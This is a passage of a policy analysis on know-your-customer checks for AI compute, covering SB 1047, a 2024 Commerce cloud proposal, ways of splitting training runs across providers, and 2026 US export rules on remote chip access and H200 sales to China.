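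Section 22604 covered few customers, but it required operators to ask them what they wanted the compute for, which is the question that matters most for safety. It was weaker on checking the answers, since the California Legislature expressly required operators to validate a customer's information only if the customer came back for another large block of compute. The section applied when a customer used resources "sufficient to train a covered model", but it did not specify a period. Almost any cluster is sufficient if the customer keeps it long enough, so operators would have needed guidance on whether to count a month, a year or the whole contract.

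The shutdown duty was also incomplete. Section 22604 required an operator to be able to promptly switch off any resources used to train or run the customer's models, but did not state when it should do so. It also did not tell operators to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as developers planning a shutdown had to. The maximum fine for an operator's first violation was $50,000, compared with a training cost of at least $100 million.

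The Commerce proposal would have required every US provider to write a customer identification programme. Providers would collect basic details from all applicants to find out who was foreign, but would verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Each provider could choose its own methods, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity.

The programme also had to include "measures for redress" for legitimate customers who failed verification. This went further than SB 1047, but it would help only customers refused over an identity check.

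Providers would certify to Commerce once a year that their programmes complied with the rule. The certification would have to include how often they had been unable to verify a foreign customer and how they had resolved each case. Commerce could inspect the written programme, but the certification would be the company's own signed statement. The department only asked for comments on whether to also require audits. These provisions would not have given customers or the public access to the figures.

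Under the proposal, the provider would report the existence of a large training run and the customer's identifying details. The proposal left the technical definition of a reportable model to later notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to find out, because "knowledge" included awareness that such a run was highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts. The 15-day deadline was short by regulatory standards, but if it ran from the start of training, a provider could meet it and still report a 29-day run when it was half finished.

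A report alone would not have let Commerce stop the training run. Heim and colleagues point out that the proposed powers to block foreign customers depended on patterns of malicious cyber activity, and did not cover a customer whose model might be dangerous later. Commerce would have had to publish any decision to use those powers, with its grounds, 30 days before a ban took effect. Customers turned away by a provider because of a ban could at least have found the rule that applied to them.

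### What happened to the Commerce proposal

Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office in January 2025. On his first day he revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training-run reports and the foreign-reseller checks. He left in place Executive Order 13984, the basis for identifying foreign customers, which he had signed at the end of his first term.

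As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the rest of the proposal is still pending or Commerce has dropped or replaced it. The parts about AI training could not go ahead on their original legal basis, and the proposal is more useful as a detailed design than as a guide to what providers must do. The November 2026 export rule gives data centres a reason to find out which customers are Chinese, but the 2024 proposal would have required broader checks.

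California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, puts its duties on the developers of large models and has no counterpart to section 22604.

### Runs divided among accounts and providers

Banks had a similar problem with thresholds. US law made them report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers broke large sums into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring. Congress later made structuring a crime.

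A developer could also split a training run across providers. Suppose it rents 100,000 chips for ten days from each of three providers in turn, saving the partly trained model and moving it to the next provider each time. At 40% utilisation, each provider supplies about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 50% warning, but together they supply just over 10²⁶. No provider has broken a per-customer rule, and none can see that a large run has taken place.

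Heim and colleagues offer two replies. First, providers should watch the rate of use as well as the total, because a cluster of 100,000 linked chips is suspicious even if the customer keeps it for only ten days. A developer that used 20,000 chips to avoid attention would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Second, a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above today's models, a developer would have to spread the training of a next-generation model over more than ten providers, and few companies can supply that much compute.

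The second reply works for a run of 10²⁷ operations but not for one slightly above the threshold, which needs only two or three providers. The rate check is better, though it also flags companies that rent large clusters for short periods to serve users. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below or well above the threshold. If that is no longer true, many honest customers will look like the developer in this example.

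Several accounts at one provider are easier to link, because the provider can compare payment details, internet addresses and contact people. But a well-advised customer can set up companies that share none of these. If five investors each own 20% of such a company, they all fall below the 25% ownership threshold, and the provider has to work out who controls it.

### What it would cost to share records

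To catch a training run split among three providers, someone has to add up the customer's usage at all three. The providers could share usage data directly, but they compete with each other and may also compete with the customer. The date and size of a rental can reveal that a company has begun training a new model. Sharing such details might also break US antitrust law, so Egan and Heim wanted the authorities to publish guidance. They took some encouragement from an earlier statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that a properly designed exchange of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

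A government register would keep the details from competitors, but officials would hold a record of every large customer's use. A third possibility is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It protects honest customers fairly well, but it matches only identifiers that are the same on both lists, so it would miss a developer that bought through a different company at each provider.

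Providers also have to share more records to detect runs that are split more ways. To find a run of 10²⁶ operations split equally among ten providers, each has to share records on every customer who uses 10²⁵ or more. For a run split among twenty, that cutoff falls to 5 × 10²⁴, so the records shared would include the start-up with its planned 6 × 10²⁴, even though its run is a small fraction of the real threshold. Even then, the total doesn't prove that the operations went into one model, because a company training two separate models at two providers looks much the same.

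As a reasonable compromise, providers could report large rentals to one public body, which could keep the records for a limited time and use them only to look for training runs that have been split up. The start-up should be able to find out that the body holds its details and correct them. Without that right, a mistaken link to another company could lead several providers to refuse the start-up at the same time.

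### Objections and replies

Identity checks can be very expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, according to the 2023 paper. Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to cost much less, because it would affect only a few rich customers and a few large providers, some of which already check that big customers can pay. That reasoning applies well to SB 1047's narrow check but poorly to the Commerce proposal, which would have covered a foreign student renting one server.

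The same breadth led critics to doubt that the Commerce checks would work. ITIF, a US technology think tank, agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off US clouds in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that the proposed solutions would be ineffective. Some earlier commenters had told the department that skilled hackers would evade identity checks. This objection is weaker against a check on large training runs. A hacker needs only a stolen credit card and a few servers for a week, but a company seeking 100,000 chips has to negotiate a contract and pay enormous bills, which makes its identity much harder to hide.

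Providers also need a reason to take the check seriously. US regulators hardly enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. SB 1047's much smaller fine for a first violation might have had little effect on a company the size of Microsoft.

Some parts of the check raise stronger privacy objections than others. A provider already has the customer's bills, contact details and chip-hours, so checking them against a threshold reveals little new. A description of what the customer is building is more sensitive, especially if the provider sells a rival product. Providers could keep these descriptions from their own AI teams and give the government only the cases a rule covers. Foreign customers might still object to being reported to the US government. The EU's highest court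 has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

Customers who dislike the checks could move to a foreign provider. Heim and colleagues concede that rules in one country could push business and risky projects elsewhere, and suggest that the United States and its allies supply advanced chips only to countries that run similar checks. That restriction could work while most advanced chips depend on US technology, but it would turn a safety check into a trade dispute with governments that disagree. The Commerce proposal also left a gap because it did not count the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies as US providers. A customer might have avoided the check by signing with one of these subsidiaries, unless it was reselling the parent's service.

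KYC checks are least useful where the developer owns the data centre, because no separate provider is there to check the customer, and a company that wants to hide a training run is unlikely to report itself. SB 1047 dealt with this partly by giving developers their own safety duties, whether they rented or owned their chips. The EU's AI Act also puts the duty on developers. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the Act's high-impact criterion, which the Act presumes is met when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues recommend inspections and whistleblower schemes for in-house compute, and extra scrutiny of close partnerships, because a provider that owns shares in a developer gains from the developer's success. Checking only rented compute would treat start-ups more strictly than the largest companies, which can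 afford to build their own clusters.

### Tying the check to a licence or a pause

In the 2023 proposal, a customer that answers the questions and matches no prohibited category gets its compute. If a licence were required, the customer would first need approval from a public authority, and the provider would have to refuse anyone who could not show it. Heim and colleagues describe versions in which a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large run, or obtained permission, before the provider gives it access to the chips.

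Licences would make some refusals much easier to explain, since a provider could point to the lack of a licence. The licensing authority would then have to make the difficult judgment, and it would need its own published criteria, deadlines and appeals. If it took six months to decide, a start-up could miss its chance to rent chips even though no provider had refused it.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department extend export licensing to foreign customers' remote use of controlled chips. A cloud provider would then need to identify the customer to know whether a licence was necessary, much as a chip seller does before shipping abroad.

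Other proposals would set a limit that no licence could override. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for a cap of 10²⁷ operations on any training run, supported by compute accounting and by chips that work only with a valid licence. Under a cap, the customer's identity matters less because a trusted company and an unknown one face the same limit. The provider mainly has to ensure that no run exceeds the cap, even one divided among several accounts.

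The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, went further in a draft treaty published in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, including the start-up's, and require supervision of runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level but only 18 days to reach the level that requires supervision. The low limit on cluster size would make it much harder to divide a forbidden run among hidden clusters. It would also bring university laboratories and small companies into a system that, in the 2023 proposal, was designed for a handful of the world's largest AI developers.

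## Whom must chip sellers and data centres refuse under US export rules?

Identity checks for large training runs are mostly not carried out in practice. But a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 already requires chip sellers and foreign data centres to check who their customers are. If a Chinese company wants to rent more than a few hundred advanced chips outside the United States, someone in the supply chain must get a licence or refuse it.

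The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The United States already required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, and the new rule adds restrictions on large rentals from foreign data centres. The rule also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme that BIS never enforced.

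### What section 744.24 covers

The main provision is a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give restricted customers more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The section also covers servers containing the chips, as well as related software and technology.

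A restricted customer is a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is therefore a restricted customer. The section also covers indirect access, which, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), includes using the compute to train or supply models for restricted companies. An AI company in Singapore that rents chips to train a model for a Shanghai bank could be covered, even though the bank never uses the chips itself.

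The section does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). A Chinese company refused by a Japanese data centre could try one in Texas, unless another rule prevented it. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would at least have required the Texan provider to identify the customer.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users, do not need a licence, but companies must report their use of this exclusion. The exclusion does not cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The same chips can run both kinds of system, so a Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 chips to recommend shoes and use them at night to train a chatbot. A data centre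 that has promised not to look at customers' code or data would struggle to notice.

Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed licence applications for certain chip exports to China and Macau case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. The National Law Review article estimates that 223 of the newer B300s are enough. Renting those B300s for 90 days at the late-November index price would cost about $3.5 million, far below SB 1047's cost threshold of $100 million.

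An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 758 of them would perform

758 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about a fortieth of SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶, which the same chips would take more than ten years to reach. If the start-up from the earlier examples were a Chinese company, its order of 32 million TPP would be nearly three times the export rule's limit.

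The limit applies to the chips' combined speed, regardless of how long the customer rents them. A Chinese company that rents 760 H100s for a day exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for five years does not, even though the second company gets about 1,700 times as much computing at the same utilisation. This makes little sense if the concern is what the customer could train, but a data centre can check the limit from the contract alone.

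The 12 million TPP limit applies across "linked data centers", so a provider cannot avoid it simply by dividing a customer's chips among its own buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three linked sites with 300 H100s each for the same Chinese customer would total 14.2 million TPP, which is over the limit, but if the sites were not linked, each would have only 4.7 million. The customer might also rent 700 chips, which is under the limit, from each of three unrelated providers, each of which would see only its own share.

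It is less clear whether a data centre must add together the compute it provides to different Chinese customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on compute for "a Restricted Country-headquartered company", while the National Law Review article refers to companies in the plural. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would both be under the limit, but together they would have 15.8 million TPP. A cautious data centre will combine their totals until BIS clarifies the point.

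### How the duty passes from seller to data centre

A chip seller cannot avoid the rule by failing to ask questions. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as in the 2024 Commerce proposal. A note to section 744.24 sets out what BIS expects a seller to do to show that it did not know.

Suppose a server maker is about to ship 4,000 chips to a data centre in Japan. The server maker must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the records show no restricted use, the server maker can ship without a licence under this section.

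If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, this is a red flag under the note. BIS will then presume that the server maker knows of a forbidden use, unless the maker resolves the doubt before shipping. An innocent reason, such as a confidentiality clause in the data centre's contracts with its customers, would not by itself remove the presumption.

The server maker must also warn the data centre that a later change to restricted use would need BIS's authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre signs up a large Chinese customer two years later, the data centre itself needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. The same applies to a company that acquired the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

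Brokers and resellers make this harder, because a data centre may rent a whole hall to a cloud company that resells the capacity to dozens of customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. They also have to keep this information up to date, since a reseller with no Chinese customers in December may have one by March.

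### Why companies may refuse more customers than they have to

Suppose the start-up with the Hong Kong investor asks the Japanese data centre for 2,000 chips. The start-up has its headquarters in London and has no parent company. Under BIS's wording, it is not a restricted customer, because neither it nor an ultimate parent is based in China. But the KYC check must cover direct and indirect ownership or control, so the Hong Kong fund's stake will probably appear in the records that the server maker sees.

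The server maker's lawyers could spend a week confirming that the fund does not control the start-up and might still hesitate. The rule, as Jones Day summarises it, also covers customers "owned or controlled by" people or companies in the listed countries, and the summary does not specify how large a stake counts. It would be quicker to tell the data centre that the sale will go ahead if the start-up takes its business elsewhere.

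Sellers also have financial reasons to refuse doubtful customers. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal export, and the company may lose later sales while it defends itself. Section 744.24 has no penalty for refusing too many customers, and if a seller wrongly refuses a lawful one during a shortage, another buyer will take the chips at the same price. When chips are plentiful, refusals cost sellers more, so some may investigate doubtful cases more carefully.

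Some sellers have reportedly warned neoclouds not to serve any Chinese clients, which seems to go further than the rule already. A Chinese company that wants 50 H100s, about a fifteenth of the limit, would need no licence under section 744.24 but might still find no one willing to serve it.

The presumption of knowledge is still sensible, because without it a seller could ask for customer records, get no reply and ship anyway. BIS could discourage unnecessary refusals by publishing what information is sufficient, including how to treat a minority investor with no control. A seller could then stop investigating once it had that information, and a data centre could tell the start-up which document was missing.

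### The extra licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose the five because it thinks companies there are too likely to pass chips on to places where US law forbids them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

This requirement does not depend on a data centre's customers. A Malaysian company that serves only Malaysian hospitals cannot get new chips until its supplier has a licence. Microsoft could receive the same chips in Malaysia without one, because the requirement exempts recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the supplier files monthly reports. Section 744.24 would still apply, so Microsoft would need authorisation to serve a Chinese customer above the 12 million limit.

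BIS can investigate and punish US companies more easily, which is a reasonable argument for treating them differently. But the exemption also gives US cloud companies an advantage over local competitors that may be just as careful about whom they serve.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved companies.

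The Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures could help officials find undeclared chips, but would not show who was renting them.

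### What happens to existing customers

Data centres that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Even a data centre that applies promptly could miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. Those that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the transition period.

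BIS argues that a rule it issued in October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), already covered some of these rentals, although the 90 days might suggest that they were legal until November. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. BIS now says that chips could be "for" a Chinese company that only rented them.

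The National Law Review article describes BIS's interpretation as a 50 percent test, under which the older rule applies if a restricted company is the main user of a data centre. The older rule can therefore apply to a data centre that is too small for section 744.24. If a Chinese company rented 300 of a data centre's 400 H100s, it would have less than half of the 12 million TPP limit but would clearly be the main user. If it rented 2,000 of a data centre's 10,000 chips, it would exceed the new limit but probably not be the main user.

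BIS's test may explain Nvidia's reported 51% rule, since a data centre that met the rule could not have a Chinese company as its main user. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* repeats the rule without citing a document or a named witness, so its link to the test is only a plausible guess.

Even if the report is accurate, meeting the quota does not ensure compliance with the November rule. A data centre that measured the quota by number of chips and had more than about 1,550 H100s could rent 49% of them to Chinese customers and exceed 12 million TPP. A small data centre with 500 H100s could rent all of them to a Chinese company without reaching the new limit, but doing so would break Nvidia's quota and, on BIS's reading, the 2023 rule.

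### Does BIS have the legal authority?

BIS's claim about the 2023 rule is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. In 2009 it wrote that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, and concludes that US export controls did not bar renting out computing capacity before November 2026. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

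The sceptics have the better argument about past rentals. A data-centre operator that read the 2009 advice could reasonably have thought that renting chips to a Chinese company was legal, since the 2023 rule did not mention rentals. If BIS penalised the operator now, it could argue that it had no fair warning. Its position would be weaker if it had bought the chips specifically for one Chinese tenant, because it would then be easier to argue that the supplier had exported them "for" that tenant.

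Whether BIS can restrict rentals from now on is a separate question. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports and re-exports of goods, as well as transfers within a foreign country. BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use the goods, so it has a fairly strong legal basis for asking a seller what a data centre will do with its chips.

The case is harder when the chips are already abroad and the data centre takes on a new customer. BIS can point out that US export law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, even if the item does not move. The data centre could reply, as BIS itself used to advise, that it is still the chips' user and is only selling a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this dispute as serious and describes the rule as an apparent expansion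 of BIS's authority under the 2018 Act.

BIS also weakened its position by supporting the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale infer from this that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS's support for the bill gives a company's lawyers a good argument against the rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule is unlawful, because an agency may ask Congress for a clearer statute even if it believes it already has the power.

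The government itself seems to have been divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency announcing its own regulation.

A court may not settle the question soon. Since 2024, US judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which would help a challenger. But Congress exempted export controls from the law that companies normally use to challenge regulations, so the first court test could come when BIS tries to penalise someone. Most data centres will probably comply rather than risk a penalty to test the rules. The Remote Access Security Act, if passed, would give BIS much clearer authority over future rentals, but it would not settle the dispute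 over rentals made since 2023.

### How restricted companies obtained chips before the rule

Some of the best-known allegations remain unproven. Tom's Hardware mentions that Nvidia B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, but does not explain how they got there. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that US officials wanted to restrict Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, but that does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law. Three other cases are better documented, and stopping them would have required different checks.

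In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments back to China. The source of the money was a much better clue than the nationality of the direct buyer, which was a US company.

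In 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a component made by TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, a company TSMC was barred from supplying. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that the component matched one it had made for Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, and the US government restricted Sophgo in January 2025. TSMC knew who had placed the order but had not established who would end up with the chips. The November rule narrows the ways a chip factory can show that such an order needs no licence.

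In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 server racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips from a US server maker, and that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was to use them. In this case nobody had to disguise the customer, and the newspaper did not report that the deal broke US rules. The racks have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the new limit. If INF Tech is still renting that capacity, Indosat needs a licence by 17 February, and on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, the original sale may have needed one too.

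## How are scarce AI chips rationed, and what must a seller prove?

Most US export rules on AI chips specify which customers a seller must refuse. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 15 January 2026 also gives American customers priority over those in China. A seller applying to supply certain chips to customers in China must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result.

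The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Before January, BIS presumed that it would deny a licence to export these chips to China or Macau. It now reviews an application case by case, provided the applicant supplies the certifications or promises to supply them before the chips leave the United States. BIS still presumes that it will deny a licence for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, such as a data centre in Malaysia.

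### What the seller certifies

| Certification | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Exports will not delay any existing or new US order, allowing for "normal lead times" | The seller's order book, delivery quotes and production plan |
| Production for China will not divert foundry capacity from chips for US users | The chip factory's schedule, and a judgment about what it would otherwise have made |
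| Exports to China and Macau will be at most 50% of US shipments of the same product | Shipment and customs records |
| The chips are not for military or weapons uses, and the buyer runs KYC checks to keep such users from renting them | The buyer's written procedures, customer records and usage logs |
| An independent US laboratory will test every shipment before export | The laboratory's certificate |

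The applicant must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. If the buyer rents out the chips, it needs BIS's agreement to pass on the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application.

The laboratory is the only outside examiner that the rule requires. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It checks that the chips are no faster than the application claims, and it may test a sample it chooses instead of every chip. This is a sensible precaution against a seller shipping a better chip under the H200's name. But the laboratory never sees the order book, so it could give the same certificate to a seller that made every American customer wait as to one that served them all first.

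The KYC certification is much harder to test. BIS can read a Chinese cloud company's procedures, but US officials can visit its data centre only with the Chinese government's cooperation, and shipping records don't show whether anyone has copied a model's weights. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, expected this part of the rule to be difficult to enforce, according to The News' *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*.

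### Does the rule still stand?

The January rule probably still stands. In its summary of the November rule on foreign data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and does not mention the January rule. But the November rule amends the same section of the export regulations, so an exporter should read the amended text before relying on the older one.

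But few chips are moving under it. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, although more Chinese buyers had obtained US licences. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It then stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carried Reuters reporting. China had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

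Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt in sales. On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, so that they could resume.

### What the 50% cap limits

If a seller has shipped 400,000 units of a chip to customers for use in the United States, it can export up to half that number, 200,000, to China and Macau. BIS describes the cap in units in its introduction to the rule but in aggregate TPP in the regulation. The two measures give the same cap for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP (15,832 for an H200). A chip designed only for China would have an allowance of zero, because none would have been shipped for use in the United States.

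The count of US shipments runs from the product's launch to the date of the application, so it never falls. Suppose the seller shipped all 400,000 of its US chips by the end of 2025. It could then send China every chip it makes this month, up to 200,000, and stay within the cap while a company in Ohio waits. The cap limits China's total but does not give the Ohio company priority.

This cap is the easiest rationing condition to check, as long as somebody adds up all the exports. The cap covers the whole product, but a server maker applying for a licence may know only its own shipments. Two exporters could each apply to send 150,000 chips against the same allowance of 200,000, and each application would appear to be within the cap even though together they exceed it.

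Washington approved ten Chinese companies, each with an allowance "understood to be up to 100,000 units", according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. If all ten got the full amount, the total would be a million chips, which would require two million US shipments. Khan estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips like the H200 to go to China, implying about four million US shipments. The rule does not require sellers or BIS to publish the number of US shipments, so outsiders cannot test either calculation.

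Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told reporters that the caps would be hard to enforce because Chinese companies had found other ways to get chips. Licensed exports are fairly easy to count, but smuggling distorts the count. For example, a seller that records 400,000 chips for American use may export 200,000 to China. If a Texas company bought 10,000 of those 400,000 chips and secretly shipped them to China, true US shipments would be 390,000 and the allowance should be 195,000. Chinese buyers could instead get 200,000 chips legally and another 10,000 illegally.

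### Who decides what a normal lead time is?

The promise not to delay American orders matters most to a customer waiting for chips, but it is also the easiest for a seller to appear to keep while still delaying those orders.

Suppose a seller receives 5,000 chips a week from the factory and has American orders for 80,000. A US cloud company that orders now joins the back of the queue, and the seller quotes 16 weeks. The seller then puts a Chinese order for 20,000 chips at the front. That order uses four weeks of production, so the quote rises to 20 weeks.

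If the cloud company ordered before the change, it has an email promising 16 weeks, which is good evidence of a delay, though the seller might reply that 16 weeks was only an estimate. If the company ordered a day after the change, its paperwork lists 20 weeks, so chips that arrive in week 20 are on time. The Chinese order delays the company by four weeks in both cases, but the company can show this only if it ordered before the change.

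A drop in production could also have lengthened the wait from 16 to 20 weeks. Even without the Chinese order, the same 80,000 American orders would take 20 weeks if the factory's output fell from 5,000 chips a week to 4,000. To tell whether exports caused the delay, an examiner would need the production figures and the sequence in which the seller filled its orders, as well as the quotes.

BIS did not define "normal lead times", so long waits become normal if a shortage lasts long enough. It could have set the figure before each application, for instance as the median time between order and delivery for US customers over the previous six months. A seller that later quoted 20 weeks when the set figure was 16 would have to explain the difference.

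The promise covers new orders as well as existing ones, so BIS would have to keep checking it after granting the licence. It also covers all of the seller's advanced chips, not just the model going to China. So Nvidia would be certifying that H200 exports do not delay an American order for Vera Rubin, its newest product. The two chips can compete for TSMC's scarce packaging capacity.

The certification about foundry capacity is meant to deal with this, but it depends on what the foundry would otherwise have done. By December 2025, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, and Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Selling that stock would divert no foundry capacity. The rest would have to come from new production, and TSMC's schedule would show when it made them but not whether an American customer would otherwise have had the slot. High-bandwidth memory, another scarce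 component, comes mostly from companies that are not foundries, so a seller could argue that the certification does not cover it.

### How BIS would check the certifications

BIS says it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate". This wording is broad enough to let BIS demand an order book, interview customers or compare one exporter's figures with another's. But BIS also decides which elements are relevant, and it has not committed to an audit, a timetable or a public report.

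BIS's paperwork estimate suggests that it expected little documentation from sellers. It predicted about 100 more licence applications a year, adding 28.3 hours of work in total, or 17 minutes each, which is too little time to document the delivery dates of every American order. However, agencies often produce such estimates by formula, so this one may mean little.

The US government also earns money from these sales by charging a 25% tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). BIS does not keep the tariff, but the Treasury would lose revenue if BIS found that exports were delaying American orders.

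The American customers have no part in the process. The rule does not require a seller that applies to export chips to tell the cloud company, so the customer best placed to contradict the certification may never know it exists.

### The GAIN AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which two members introduced on 31 October 2025, would have included those customers. It would have required anyone seeking a licence to export advanced chips to China or another "country of concern" to certify that Americans had a right of first refusal.

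Suppose a seller has agreed to supply 20,000 chips to a company in Shenzhen. The seller would first have to give public notice and allow at least 15 days for inquiries. If an American start-up asked for 2,000 of the chips on the same terms, the seller would have to give it preference, provided the start-up took material steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days. The start-up in London from the earlier examples would have no such right, because the bill protects only "United States persons".

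The other 18,000 chips could still not go to Shenzhen unless the seller also met these conditions:

- It had no backlog of American requests for the same or a comparable chip.
- It could not reasonably foresee that the export would cause a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American customers, in the next 12 months.
- It was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

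The backlog test is the strictest part. A seller would have a backlog if it could not fill even one American purchase order, or one formal request stating quantity, price and delivery date, within "commercially standard" lead times. During a general shortage, the test would come close to a ban. A company with no real need for chips could also block a sale by submitting a request, so the bill told BIS to write rules for requests not made in good faith.

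"Commercially standard" is a slightly better test than "normal" because it refers to the industry's practice, not just the seller's own. But Nvidia leads the market by so much that Nvidia's own delivery times may be the industry standard.

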